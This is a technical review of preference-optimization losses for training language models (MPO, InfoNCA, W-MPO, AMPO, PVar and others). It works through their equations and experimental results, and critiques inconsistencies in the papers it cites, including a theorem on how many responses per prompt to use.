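Gupta and colleagues raise a weak objection to this resting point, calling it suboptimal because it matches the targets with log-ratios, when matching them with the policy's own probabilities might be better. Chen and colleagues prove that, if the responses come from the reference model and the policy is flexible enough, InfoNCA's minimum is the policy that maximizes reward minus the KL penalty. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from this same policy, which depends on log-ratios because the penalty does. (With the factor $\beta$ that Chen and colleagues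 use in practice, the strength of the penalty is $\alpha\beta$.) Matching raw probabilities would also require two equally good answers to be equally probable even if one were ten times as long. However, Chen and colleagues' proof doesn't fully cover training on UltraFeedback, whose responses come from other models.

They also complain, correctly, that InfoNCA can raise the probability of a bad response, or at least keep it from vanishing. If the share of the response scored 3 drops below its target of 3%, InfoNCA pushes it back up. But the target is relative to the other three responses and to the reference model, so it doesn't mean that the policy gives that answer 3% of the time. Developers can also lower the target to below 0.001% by setting $\alpha=0.5$. For middling responses, a target above zero is an advantage, and tied responses get equal targets.

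InfoNCA's more serious problem is that it relies on score gaps. The gap between 9 and 8 has to mean the same as the gap between 4 and 3, and $\alpha$ has to suit the scorer's scale. For MPO, it matters only whether each score is above or below the mean. Matching a distribution is better justified if the gaps are reliable. Otherwise, InfoNCA will reproduce the scorer's errors.

InfoNCA can also make good responses less likely. Chen and colleagues' second method, NCA, prevents this. For each response separately, it balances an upward push of strength $t_i$ against a downward push of strength $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of responses, so the scaled log-ratio settles at $\log(Kt_i)$. For the four scores with $\alpha=2$, these values are +0.95, −0.05, −1.05 and −2.05. The best response can't settle below its starting probability because its target $t_i$ is at least $1/K$.

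Chen and colleagues tested this on pairs of answers to reasoning problems. DPO lowered a Mixtral-8×7B model's average score on eight benchmarks from 56.3 to 50.1, while NCA raised it to 57.9. They suggest that NCA did better because the preferred answer to a reasoning problem is often the correct one, so lowering its probability harms performance.

### Rankings and pairs

A Plackett–Luce loss uses the order of the whole group. The model picks the best response from all four with probability proportional to $u_i$, then the next best from the remaining three, and so on. The loss is the negative log of the probability of the observed order:

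$$\mathcal L_{\text{PL}}=-\log\left[\frac{u_1}{u_1+u_2+u_3+u_4}\cdot\frac{u_2}{u_2+u_3+u_4}\cdot\frac{u_3}{u_3+u_4}\right].$$

At the start, the three factors are 1/4, 1/3 and 1/2. The lowest-ranked response loses in all three picks, so it gets the strongest downward push.

| Loss | What it uses from the scores | First pushes on 9, 7, 5, 3 | Where it settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPO, unweighted | Side of the mean | +0.25, +0.25, −0.25, −0.25 | Rejected share goes to zero, with no fixed split among preferred responses |
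| InfoNCA, $\alpha=2$ | Size of the gaps | +0.39, −0.01, −0.16, −0.22 | Shares of 64%, 24%, 9% and 3% |
| Plackett–Luce | Order | +0.75, +0.42, −0.08, −1.08 | Every gap grows without limit |
| DPO on all pairs | Order | +1.5, +0.5, −0.5, −1.5 | Every gap grows without limit |

The pattern of the pushes matters more than their overall size, which the learning rate can offset. Unlike MPO, Plackett–Luce and all-pairs DPO separate the response scored 9 from the one scored 7, but no finite gap between the scaled log-ratios minimizes their losses. If human judges preferred the first response in 73% of comparisons, DPO's loss would be smallest at a gap of one. But sorting by score gives the same order every time, so a wider gap always lowers the loss. Training therefore pushes even the second-best response's share towards zero, however close its score is to the best.

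### Sets without a forced order

A full ranking also needs an order for tied responses, which the scores don't provide. Several losses from 2026 keep the Plackett–Luce model but leave the order of ties unspecified. *Mult-DPO* (Zhu, Steck and colleagues, 2026) addresses recommender systems, where a user may like several items without ranking them. It sums the probabilities of all rankings that place the liked items above all the rest.

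This condition is stricter than MPO's. If the preferred responses have $u$ values of 3 and 3 and the rejected ones have values of 1 and 1, the probability that both preferred responses rank above both rejected ones is 45%. If the preferred values are instead 5.9 and 0.1, the probability falls to 4%, but MPO's loss stays the same. The exact likelihood therefore penalizes a policy that lets the $u$ value of one preferred response fall close to zero.

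For $k$ preferred items the exact sum has $k!$ terms, or $2^k$ in a shorter form, so Zhu and colleagues replace it with

$$\mathcal L_{\text{Mult}}=-\sum_{i\in Y^+}\log\frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}.$$

They prove that this loss is, up to a constant, an upper bound on the exact loss. Each preferred item now has its own term, and the loss is lowest when they all have the same share, $1/k$. This prevents abandonment but assumes that all the preferred items are equally good, which isn't in the data. The loss even pushes down a preferred item's share when it rises above $1/k$.

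MPO's loss, the exact likelihood and Zhu and colleagues' replacement differ only when more than one response is preferred. With scores of 10, 6, 6 and 6, only the first response is preferred, so all three are the same.

The exact sum is practical to compute for the small groups usual in language model training, although Zhu and colleagues call it infeasible even for moderate $k$. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* describes POLPO, which computes the sum exactly during on-policy training. On coding tasks with eight responses per prompt, training with POLPO took less than 0.1% longer than with GRPO.

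POLPO also does away with the single score and ranks one program above another only if the first passes every test that the second passes and at least one more. Suppose program A passes tests 1 and 2, program B passes only test 3, and program C passes only test 1. A ranks above C, but B is not comparable with either. Three of the six possible rankings put A above C, and when their probabilities are added, the loss no longer depends on B.

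In a controlled experiment, a small policy learned to write variants of FizzBuzz, a standard programming exercise, with 60 tests per program. POLPO reached a 90% chance of writing a fully correct program in all 15 runs, after about 100,000 sampled programs on average. GRPO, scored by the fraction of tests passed, reached that level in 7 of 15 runs within 512,000 programs. In one setting, GRPO's programs at an intermediate checkpoint passed 98% of tests on average but had only a 0.03% chance of passing one particular test. A version of POLPO that ranked programs by the fraction of tests passed also did worse than the full method, so the benefit came at least partly from the comparisons, not just the form of the loss.

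Other losses use more than two levels, which Gupta and colleagues left to future work. If four responses score 10, 6, 6 and 2, the mean is 6, and MPO rejects both middling responses along with the worst. Zhu and colleagues' multi-level version contrasts the 10 with everything below it and then the two 6s with the 2, so the middling responses lose the first comparison and win the second.

In *SMPRO*, Swetha, Meng and colleagues do something similar for models that answer questions about images, but without a scorer. They collect one set of answers to the original image, one to a slightly noisy copy and one to a very noisy copy, and assume that more noise means worse answers. A differentiable sorting network, which is a series of soft compare-and-swap steps, turns the log-ratios into probabilities that each answer lands at each rank. The loss is lower when answers land anywhere within their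 own set's ranks. This avoids scorer bias, but an answer to a noisy image counts as bad even if it happens to be good.

### REFA and the length shortcut

Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *REFA*, removed the reference model from the set-contrast loss, so that training needs only one model. In place of the log-ratio they use the average log-probability per token (a token is a word or part of a word):

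$$v(y)=\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big),\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{REFA}}=-\log\frac{V^+}{V^++\gamma V^-}.$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens, $V^+$ and $V^-$ are the totals of $v(y)$ over the preferred and rejected sets, and $\gamma$ sets how heavily the rejected set counts. Dividing by length is necessary because a longer text almost always has a lower total log-probability. The values of $v(y)$ differ from the start, so the first updates depend on the probability the model already assigns to each response. The minimum still occurs where every rejected response has zero probability.

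Gupta and colleagues argue that dividing by length creates a new loophole. Language models tend to become more certain as a coherent text goes on, so a shorter text has a lower average log-probability. A model could then lower the score of bad responses by cutting them short, without learning what was wrong with them. They call this the URSLA shortcut, after their conjecture "Uncertainty Reduction with Sequence Length Assertion".

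The evidence supports the premise better than the conclusion. Average uncertainty per token fell with length for Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback. But the responses in a training set have fixed lengths, so an update can only change how readily the policy ends the answers it later generates.

REFA's remedy acts on the end-of-sequence token, which the model produces to finish an answer. For each response, preferred or rejected, the loss gains a penalty

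$$\lambda\,P_\theta(\text{end at }|y|)\,\max(0,\,T-|y|),$$

where $T$ is the length of the longest response in the group. If the lengths are 100, 100, 200 and 800 tokens, the shortfalls are 700, 700, 600 and 0. With $\lambda=0.00005$, a value that worked well in their tests, the penalty on a 100-token response is at most 0.035, small beside a loss of around 0.7. Raising $\lambda$ made the trained model's answers longer.

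The penalty closes one length loophole by directly favouring longer responses. It discourages the model from ending good short answers as well as bad ones, and the longest response sets the target even if it is the worst of the four. Gupta and colleagues offer two alternatives for developers who want shorter answers. One rewards the model for ending where the training response ended. The other penalizes ending before a chosen number of tokens and rewards ending after it. With a target of 256 tokens, average length moved towards the target as $\lambda$ grew, but answer quality was best at a moderate $\lambda$.

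The same paper includes a version of InfoNCA that matches the targets with the policy's own probabilities, much as Gupta and colleagues had suggested when they objected to the original. In four comparisons, its length-controlled win rate (the share of wins against a fixed model on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, adjusted for answer length) was 2.3 to 6.9 points below that of the set-contrast version. This favours set contrast when there is no reference model, but the comparisons don't test the original InfoNCA, whose justification depends on having one.

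## Weighting and selecting responses by their distance from the mean

The unweighted set-contrast loss at first treats the responses scored 9 and 7 alike, and those scored 5 and 3 alike. SWEPO and its 2025 successor W-MPO ("weighted MPO") instead weight each response by its deviation from the mean. Other methods keep a few responses, pairs or prompts and discard the rest, which amounts to weights of one and zero.

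### An exponential weight

W-MPO adds a multiple of the deviation to each response's scaled log-ratio before it computes the preferred set's share. Write $d_i$ for the deviation and $c$ for the multiple. The loss exponentiates the sum, so

$$e^{\beta\rho_i+c\,d_i}=e^{c\,d_i}\,u_i .$$

Adding $c\,d_i$ to the log-ratio therefore multiplies the response's term in the loss by $e^{c\,d_i}$. With $c=0.5$, a response 1 point above the mean has a weight of 1.65, and a response 3 points above has a weight of 4.48.

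Gupta and colleagues argue that the model learns most from exceptionally good and exceptionally bad responses. They liken the deviation weights to importance sampling and curriculum learning, but the weights neither correct for sampling from a different distribution, as importance sampling does, nor change the examples as training goes on, as a curriculum does. A better argument for the weights is that a response scored 3 points above the mean is probably better than average even if its score is off by a point, while a response scored 0.2 points above may not be.

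The 2024 version also allowed weights equal to the absolute deviation raised to the power 0, 1 or 2. With a power of 2, scores of 9, 7, 5 and 3 get weights of 9, 1, 1 and 9. A response exactly at the mean then gets a weight of zero and drops out of the loss. Exponential weighting would give it a weight of 1 and keep it in the rejected set.

### Two rules under one name

The weight of a response below the mean depends on whether $d_i$ keeps its minus sign. Gupta and colleagues use the absolute deviation in the main text of the 2025 version, so a very bad response gets a large weight. In the appendix, both the formula and the step-by-step algorithm use the signed deviation, so the same response gets a small weight. The 2024 version has the same conflict between its definition of the weights, which drops the sign, and its algorithm, which keeps it.

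With $c=0.5$ and all log-ratios at zero, the two rules give these weights and first pushes (a plus sign raises the response):

| Score | Deviation | Weight, absolute rule | Push | Weight, signed rule | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | +3 | 4.48 | +0.37 | 4.48 | +0.09 |
| 7 | +1 | 1.65 | +0.13 | 1.65 | +0.03 |
| 5 | −1 | 1.65 | −0.13 | 0.61 | −0.09 |
| 3 | −3 | 4.48 | −0.37 | 0.22 | −0.03 |

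In this group, the absolute rule works as Gupta and colleagues intend. Under the signed rule, the worst response gets the weakest downward push, about a third of the push on the response scored 5. All four pushes are also smaller than under the absolute rule, because the preferred set starts with 88% of the weighted total, as if the policy had already learned most of the contrast.

A group of two shows the difference most clearly. Both deviations have the same size, so the absolute weights are equal and cancel, and the loss is exactly DPO's. The signed rule gives

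$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta[\rho_\theta(y_w)-\rho_\theta(y_l)]+c\,(r_w-r_l)\big).$$

With $c=0.5$, the initial push is 0.05 for a pair scored 9 and 3, and 0.38 for a pair scored 9 and 8. The signed rule therefore starts by pushing about eight times as hard on the near-tie as on the clear case, which is the opposite of the stated aim.

Gupta and colleagues probably weighted responses by the absolute value of their deviation from the mean. The code printed in their appendix takes the absolute value, and they call the method "absolute deviation weighting" when they discuss its limitations. But anyone who implements W-MPO from the algorithm in the appendix, rather than the code, will train with a different loss.

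Under either rule, the weights affect the course of training more than its end point. Like the unweighted loss, the weighted loss is lowest when every rejected response has zero probability, because multiplying a response's term by a positive number doesn't change where the minimum is.

### When a weight weakens the push

Even the absolute rule doesn't always strengthen the push on an outlier. If the scores are 10, 6, 6 and 6, only the response scored 10 is preferred. Its first push is +0.75 without weights, +0.52 with $c=0.5$ and +0.29 with $c=1$. The push shrinks because the weight raises the preferred set's share from the start, and the push is smaller when that share is higher.

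By contrast, weighting strengthens the push on a lone bad response. For scores of 6, 6, 6 and 2, the push on the worst response is −0.25 without weights, −0.48 with $c=0.5$ and −0.71 with $c=1$. Without weights, groups with one excellent response have more influence than groups with one terrible response. A moderate weight therefore corrects this imbalance, but a large weight reverses it.

The absolute rule also does little to distinguish between prompts. Scores of 6.3, 6.1, 5.9 and 5.7 produce a total upward push of 0.5, the same as scores of 9, 7, 5 and 3. The weights redistribute influence within a group, but a group of near-ties has as much influence as one with clear differences.

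### The scale in the printed code

The strength of the weighting depends on $c$, which Gupta and colleagues call $\alpha$. They give conflicting advice about its value, reporting in one appendix that $\alpha=10$ works well and in another that $\alpha=0.1$ is best.

The printed code helps to explain the conflict. It divides the scores by $\alpha$, takes each absolute deviation, adds it to the log-ratio, and multiplies the sum by $\beta$. The weight is therefore

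$$e^{\beta|d_i|/\alpha},\qquad\text{so}\qquad c=\beta/\alpha .$$

With $\beta=0.01$, the value in many of their runs, the effect on scores of 9, 7, 5 and 3 is as follows:

| $\alpha$ in the code | Weight for a deviation of 3 | First pushes on 9 and 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.003 | +0.250, +0.250 |
| 1 | 1.03 | +0.252, +0.248 |
| 0.1 | 1.35 | +0.275, +0.225 |
| 0.01 | 20.1 | +0.44, +0.06 |

If the code is right, $\alpha=10$ effectively turns the weighting off. But the two recommendations agree if the 10 is a multiplier and the 0.1 is a divisor, since multiplying by 10 is the same as dividing by 0.1. This would also explain why Gupta and colleagues call $\alpha=1$ "smaller" and $\alpha=0.01$ "very large", because the corresponding multipliers are 1 and 100.

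Their results fit this reading. On a Mistral-7B model, the length-controlled win rate fell from 20.3% at $\alpha=0.1$ to 14.43% at $\alpha=0.01$. Weights of up to 20 are a more likely cause of such a large drop than the compressed score differences they blame. Compressed differences would make the weights almost equal, which should give about the same result as the 18.4% that unweighted MPO reached on the same model.

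This reading is based only on the printed code, which can't be an exact copy of what they ran. The printed function uses a setting from an object it never receives, so it would stop with an error.

If this reading is correct, the best weighting was mild, with a response 3 points from the mean counting about a third more than one at the mean. Raising $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.05, the top of the range recommended for off-policy training, increases that response's weight from 1.35 to 4.48, so a developer who changes $\beta$ to control the policy's drift also changes the weighting. A scorer with a different scale also requires a new $\alpha$.

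### One best response against chosen negatives

Training on every response becomes expensive when a prompt has dozens of them. Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2025), in *AMPO*, sampled 32 responses per UltraFeedback prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and scored them with a reward model. They kept the highest-scoring response as the only preferred one and chose $k$ of the others as negatives, meaning rejected responses. They compared three ways to choose them:

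- **BottomK** takes the $k$ lowest scores.
- **Coreset** sorts the responses into $k$ clusters by meaning, using numerical representations of the texts (embeddings), and takes the lowest-scoring response from each cluster.
- **Opt-Select** looks for $k$ negatives that lie close in meaning to as many bad responses as possible.

Opt-Select minimizes

$$\sum_{i} e^{\bar r-r_i}\,\min_{j\in S}\,\text{distance}(i,j),$$

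where $S$ is the set of chosen negatives. A low score makes the weight $e^{\bar r-r_i}$ large, so the method tries hardest to place a negative near the bad responses. The search starts with a random set and swaps members in and out as long as this lowers the total. Gupta and colleagues prove that a set which no single swap can improve costs at most five times the minimum.

They also prove that the best set under this formula leads to the highest expected reward. The proof assumes that the sampled responses are the only possible answers and that, when training drives one response to zero probability, responses with similar meanings must become unlikely too. Real models don't have to behave this way. For example, "The capital is Paris" and "The capital is Lyon" are close in wording and topic, but training should make the correct one more likely and the other less likely.

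The formula can even choose a good response as a negative. Suppose two poor answers scored 0.2 lie at either end of a line, with a good answer scored 0.8 halfway between them and the best answer, scored 0.9, at almost the same point as the good one. If the formula can pick only one negative, it picks the answer scored 0.8, because that answer is the closest to all the others. The weights do little to prevent this because scores run from 0 to 1, so the worst response weighs at most $e$ (about 2.7) times as much as the best. Coreset has a related weakness, since it takes a negative from every cluster, including one that contains only good answers.

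| Method | Length-controlled win rate | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.4 | 26.9 | 7.93 |
| SimPO, best against worst | 47.6 | 34.6 | 7.51 |
| BottomK | 50.8 | 35.3 | 8.11 |
| Coreset | 52.4 | 39.4 | 8.12 |
| Opt-Select | 51.6 | 37.9 | 7.96 |

Arena-Hard is a set of 500 technical requests, scored by win rate against a fixed model. The comparison with SimPO changes both the number of responses and the loss, so it doesn't isolate the effect of selection, but comparing the three AMPO versions does. Coreset beat BottomK by 1.6 points on length-controlled win rate, which is close to the standard errors of about 1.5 that the W-MPO paper reports for similar models. Its lead on Arena-Hard was a more convincing 4.1 points. Choosing negatives with a wide range of meanings therefore seems to have helped more than choosing those with the lowest scores.

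AMPO's loss also uses the signed deviation. If the best response scores 9 and the negatives score 7, 5 and 3, the signed rule with $c=0.5$ pushes down the response scored 7 more than seven times as hard as the one scored 3.

### How far below the mean

If responses with rewards far from the mean are the most useful for training, the lowest-reward response in a large sample should make the best negative. *Finding the Sweet Spot* tests this for DPO pairs by sampling 200 responses per prompt and selecting seven: those with the highest and lowest rewards, and those nearest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. The seven can form 21 kinds of pair, and training four models separately on each kind produced 84 trained models.

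Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a length-controlled win rate of 48.18% when trained on pairs of responses whose rewards were two standard deviations above and below the mean. This was about 3 points higher than when it was trained on pairs of the highest- and lowest-reward responses. The highest-lowest pairs gave the lowest training loss, which suggests that the model learned to tell the two responses apart without learning much that applied elsewhere. The lowest-reward response of 200 may be broken in some obvious way that makes this easy.

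Pairs with a small gap did much worse. When the rejected response was one standard deviation above the mean and the preferred response was two above, the win rate was only 34.63%. Even so, none of the 84 models did worse than its starting model.

The researchers also tried selecting the responses nearest to three and four standard deviations from the mean, and found no real difference from using the highest and lowest scores. This is little evidence about more extreme responses, because there were hardly any. If scores follow a normal distribution, the lowest of 200 averages about 2.7 standard deviations below the mean, so the response nearest to −3 or −4 is usually the lowest one.

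Their recipe rejects the lowest-reward response of five random ones, which only roughly approximates the response two standard deviations below the mean. If rewards are normally distributed, the lowest of five is on average only about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean. The recipe may work because any clearly bad but ordinary response can serve as the rejected one.

The recipe is also only modestly better than the best simple alternative, DPO with five samples per prompt. The recipe reached 49.1% with 400 samples per prompt, and Meng and colleagues had already reported 48.2% for DPO with five. The usual method, which trains on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses, reached 42.0% with the same 400 samples, so most of the recipe's improvement came from avoiding the damage that a very large sample does to that method.

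These results don't contradict W-MPO's weights, because W-MPO's groups have at most five responses. In a group of $n$ responses, no score can be more than $\sqrt{n-1}$ group standard deviations from the group mean. This limit is 1.73 for four responses and 2 for five, so by this measure no response in W-MPO can lie beyond the point at which the rejected responses became less useful.

### Filtering and reshaping the gaps

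Developers can also select whole pairs by the gap between the two responses' scores, often called the reward margin. A small margin may mean the label is wrong. According to *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a reward model scores the rejected response at least as high as the preferred one in 20–30% of the pairs in popular datasets. Filtering out these pairs and those with small margins improved results across several models and benchmarks.

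Beyond this, a stricter filter may make little difference. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) studied a method that alternates between having a stronger model rate the policy's responses alongside a reference answer and using DPO to train on pairs whose ratings differ by at least a set amount. Raising this minimum from 1 to 5 points cut the number of pairs by almost 99%, from 148,764 to 1,815, but the length-controlled win rate stayed between 36.60% and 38.99%, with the best result at a minimum of 3. They trained only one model at each setting, so differences of this size may be noise.

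The best weight for large gaps can also differ between datasets. *$\xi$-DPO* (2026) measures gaps by how strongly the policy favours the preferred response, and gives less weight to pairs whose gap already exceeds a threshold. On a Llama 3 dataset with small gaps, a threshold at the 95th percentile of the initial gaps worked well, while one at the 99.9th percentile led to repetitive text. On a Mistral dataset with large gaps, the 99.9th percentile worked better than the 95th. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) argues more broadly that selection by outside scores treats quality as a property of the data alone, regardless of the model being trained.

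In *RMO*, Ru, Huang and Zhang (2026) try to reshape the whole distribution of gaps. They too measure each gap as the difference between the policy's log-probabilities for the two responses. Their method filters out doubtful pairs, arranges the training batches (the sets of pairs used for each update) so that each contains a wide range of gaps, and adds a loss term that penalizes gaps below the median. On four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, the full method's length-controlled win rates against each model's starting version were 5.3 to 5.8 points higher than DPO's.

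The evidence for the batching step is odd because the changes in win rate don't match the size of the changes in variance. The high-variance arrangement raised the variance of the gaps within a batch by only 7–8% over random batches, but raised length-controlled win rates by 2.1 to 3.9 points. A deliberately bad arrangement removed about 97% of the variance, but lowered win rates by only 0.3 to 1.1 points for three of the four models. If variance within the batch drove the gains, removing nearly all of it should have hurt far more than a small increase helped. The raw win rates have a standard error of about 1.75 points, so chance may account for part of this pattern.

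The filter also has a sign problem. Ru and colleagues want to discard some pairs with small gaps, but their printed formula keeps a pair of gap size $x$ with probability

$$\tfrac12\Big[1-\tanh\Big(\frac{x-\tau}{\gamma}\Big)\Big].$$

With their values $\tau=14$ and $\gamma=1$, the printed formula keeps almost every pair with a gap of 10 and almost none with a gap of 20. The typical gap was well over 100, so it would discard most of the data. They report removing only 6%, so they probably ran the filter with the opposite sign.

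### Choosing prompts by the spread of their responses

Selecting prompts does something that W-MPO's weights don't, which is to give more influence to groups whose responses clearly differ. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, measure the spread with preference variance, or PVar. A reward model scores several responses to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model turns each score gap into a predicted preference. PVar is the average squared distance of these predictions from 50%:

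$$\text{PVar}=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\Big(\sigma(r_i-r_j)-\tfrac12\Big)^2 .$$

The variance of the preference probabilities across pairs of responses ranges from 0, when all the responses have the same score, to nearly 0.25, when every comparison has a near-certain winner. Under the Bradley-Terry model, scores of 9, 7, 5 and 3 give a variance of 0.19, and scores of 6.3, 6.1, 5.9 and 5.7 give 0.008.

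When the gaps between scores are small, PVar is about one eighth of the scores' variance, which is their average squared deviation from the mean. This is because $\sigma(z)-\tfrac12$ is about $z/4$ near zero, so each term is about $z^2/16$, and the average squared gap between two responses is twice the variance. PVar levels off when the gaps are large, so one extreme score can't make a prompt look far more useful than the rest. If the worst response in the first group scored −50 instead of 3, the largest score gap would grow from 6 to 59, but PVar would rise only from 0.19 to 0.21.

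Guo and colleagues prove that the size of DPO's update for a prompt is at most a constant times the cube root of PVar. This upper limit doesn't show that a high PVar leads to a large or useful update. The basic version of the proof calculates PVar from the policy's own implied preferences, which are all 50% at the start of training. PVar is therefore zero for every prompt at that point, even though DPO is already making large updates. A second version uses the reward model's PVar but adds error terms that could be larger than PVar.

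In the main experiment, they sampled responses to each prompt and paired the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. They then trained separate models on the half of the prompts with the highest PVar, a random half, and the half with the lowest. The length-controlled win rates were:

| Model and prompts | Highest PVar | Random | Lowest PVar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | 36.2 | 34.9 | 34.8 |
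| Llama-3.1-8B, Chatbot Arena | 36.2 | 33.6 | 32.9 |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 31.2 | 31.0 | 30.1 |
| Mistral-7B, Chatbot Arena | 32.5 | 29.1 | 28.2 |

The order is the same in every row, which is some evidence that it is not due to chance, but the advantage over random prompts ranges from 0.2 to 3.4 points. The advantage is larger for Chatbot Arena, a collection of real users' conversations.

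PVar also beat selection by the largest score gap in all six of Guo and colleagues' comparisons, by 0.4 to 2.1 points. Its lead was widest with the middle-sized reward model on both datasets, contrary to their claim that the lead grows when the reward model is small and unreliable.

In Guo and colleagues' most striking result, a model trained on the tenth of UltraFeedback's prompts with the highest PVar reached 34.3%, while a model trained on all the prompts reached 32.5%. They describe UltraFeedback's labels as human, but the labels come from GPT-4. More importantly, they didn't train a model on a random tenth for comparison. The model trained on all the prompts had stopped improving before the end of training, so a random tenth might have done nearly as well.

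### The case for random selection

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled comparison of active and random selection in online DPO, where the policy writes new responses throughout training. Their active method first picked the prompts on which the policy was most uncertain, then the response pairs with the largest gap between the policy's own scaled log-ratios. The random method picked pairs at random and used the same number of labels. The tests covered four models with up to 7 billion parameters and several judges, from a small reward model to GPT-5.

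Active selection brought no consistent gain in win rate, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long. Oh and colleagues suggest that a capable model's responses are already varied and relevant enough for it to learn well from random pairs.

The exception was Gemma-2B, the most fragile model, when it was trained to avoid harmful answers. With random pairs, its average accuracy on general benchmarks fell by 9.55 points under one judge and 12.35 under another, with standard deviations around 15 because only some runs collapsed. With active selection, accuracy changed by less than half a point under either judge, though selection did not make the model clearly better at avoiding harmful answers.

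Oh and colleagues tested only one selection method, which chose pairs before anyone had scored them. PVar and AMPO use a reward model's scores, so they can draw on information that this method lacked. Still, the result is a strong reason to include a random control, which AMPO's experiments lack. None of them trained a model to prefer the best response over $k$ negatives picked at random from the other 31.

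## Whether more responses per prompt reduce bias

Gupta and colleagues give a theoretical argument for keeping more responses instead of discarding some. The SWEPO and MPO papers both contain a theorem that training on more responses per prompt reduces "alignment bias", and they give length, format, safety, cultural and annotator bias as examples. The theorem is sound as a statement about averages of random samples, but applying it to a trained model is problematic.

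### The theorem and its assumptions

Let $a(y)$ be any attribute of a response that has a numerical value, such as its length in words. Write $\mu_{\mathcal A}$ for the average of this attribute over acceptable responses, and $\mu_\theta^{(k)}$ for its average over the responses that the policy writes after training on $k$ preferred and $k$ rejected responses per prompt. Both averages run over all prompts. Gupta and colleagues define the bias as the absolute gap between the two, and their theorem is

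$$\mathbb{E}\,\big|\mu_\theta^{(k)}-\mu_{\mathcal A}\big|\;\le\;\frac{\sigma_{\max}}{\sqrt k}.$$

Here $\sigma_{\max}$ is an upper limit on the attribute's standard deviation among the acceptable responses to any one prompt. If acceptable answers typically differ from their average length by 100 words, the bound is 100 words with one preferred response per prompt, 50 with four, and 10 with a hundred.

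The theorem has four assumptions:

- The attribute has a finite variance among the acceptable responses to each prompt.
- The same upper limit on this variance holds for every prompt.
- The preferred responses are independent random draws from the acceptable ones.
- The model has enough capacity to represent the true distribution, given sufficient data.

The first two are harmless, since real answers have a maximum length. The other two cause the problems.

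In an ICLR abstract, Gupta and colleagues describe the result as a bound on the deviation from the "true acceptable-response distribution". This overstates the theorem, which covers only an average. If acceptable answers all have about 200 words, a model that wrote only 50-word and 350-word answers could still match their average length.

### The proof

The proof has six steps.

1. For each prompt $x$, take the average attribute of its $k$ preferred responses, $\bar a_x=\frac1k\sum_i a(y_{x,i})$.
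2. Because the responses are independent draws from the acceptable ones, the expected value of $\bar a_x$ is the true average for that prompt, $\mu_x$, and its variance is $\sigma_x^2/k$.
3. The expected distance of any random quantity from its mean is at most its standard deviation, so $\mathbb{E}|\bar a_x-\mu_x|\le\sigma_x/\sqrt k\le\sigma_{\max}/\sqrt k$.
4. This holds for every prompt, so it also holds for the average over prompts.
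5. Set the trained model's average equal to the average of the preferred responses, $\mu_\theta^{(k)}=\mathbb{E}_x[\bar a_x]$.
6. The gap between two overall averages is at most the average of the gaps on single prompts, which gives the bound.

Steps 1 to 4 are textbook statistics. Step 2 shows that the sample average has no estimator bias for any $k$, including $k=1$, so increasing $k$ only reduces its sampling error.

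Step 5 is the only one that mentions the trained model, and Gupta and colleagues assert it without deriving it from their loss.

### The missing link to the loss

Step 5 would be true of a model with unlimited capacity trained only to imitate the $k$ preferred responses. It would learn to write each of them with probability $1/k$, so the average length of its responses would equal theirs.

The set-contrast loss doesn't fix how the preferred responses divide their total. Suppose the two preferred responses to a prompt have 100 and 300 words. Step 5 requires the model's answers to average 200 words, but the loss is just as low if almost all of the increase goes to the 300-word response. The loss also doesn't directly constrain responses outside the dataset, which make up nearly everything the model will write. The capacity assumption doesn't help, since a model that could represent the right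 distribution might not reach it by minimizing this loss.

The best policy under the usual preference-training objective is the reference model reweighted to favor high-scoring responses, not the distribution of acceptable responses. Its average length therefore depends on the reference model and the scorer.

The six steps of the proof don't use the group mean, the deviation weights or the rejected responses, so the same proof would apply to DPO on all pairs made from the same responses, or to fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone. Gupta and colleagues conclude that their theory gives "strong justification" for SWEPO over pairwise methods, but this theorem can only support using more responses, not choosing one loss over another.

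### One prompt and sixty thousand prompts

Even if step 5 were true, the bound would greatly overstate the benefit of extra responses. Samples that are too long on some prompts tend to offset samples that are too short on others, and step 6 does not account for this.

Suppose a dataset has 60,000 prompts, slightly fewer than UltraFeedback, with one preferred response each and the same spread of 100 words. If the draws are independent, the standard error of the overall average is $100/\sqrt{60{,}000}$, or about 0.4 words. With four preferred responses per prompt, the theorem's bound falls from 100 words to 50, but the standard error falls only from about 0.4 words to 0.2. The standard error depends on the total number of responses, so one response to each of 240,000 prompts would give the same standard error as four responses to each of 60,000.

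Suppose the scorer rates long answers too highly, so that the preferred responses are on average 20 words longer than those a fair scorer would choose. If additional responses have the same excess, the average remains 20 words too long. Of the five biases Gupta and colleagues list, annotator bias comes from the scorer by definition, and the other four often will too.

### Preferred responses are not random draws

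In practice, the excess can grow with the size of the group, because a scorer picks the preferred responses. Suppose that all the responses to a prompt are equally good, that their lengths follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 100 words, and that scores have a correlation of 0.3 with length. A fair choice would make the preferred responses no longer than the rest on average. If scores are also normally distributed, the biased scorer's choices are too long by these amounts:

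| Responses per prompt | Excess words, top half preferred | Excess words, only the best preferred | Sampling error of the top half over 60,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17 | 17 | at most 0.4 |
| 4 | 20 | 31 | at most 0.3 |
| 8 | 22 | 43 | at most 0.2 |
| 32 | 23 | 62 | at most 0.1 |

As the number of responses per prompt grows, the excess levels off at about 24 words if half the group counts as preferred, but keeps growing if only the best response does. This is a reason to split a group near its middle, though it is unrelated to the theorem.

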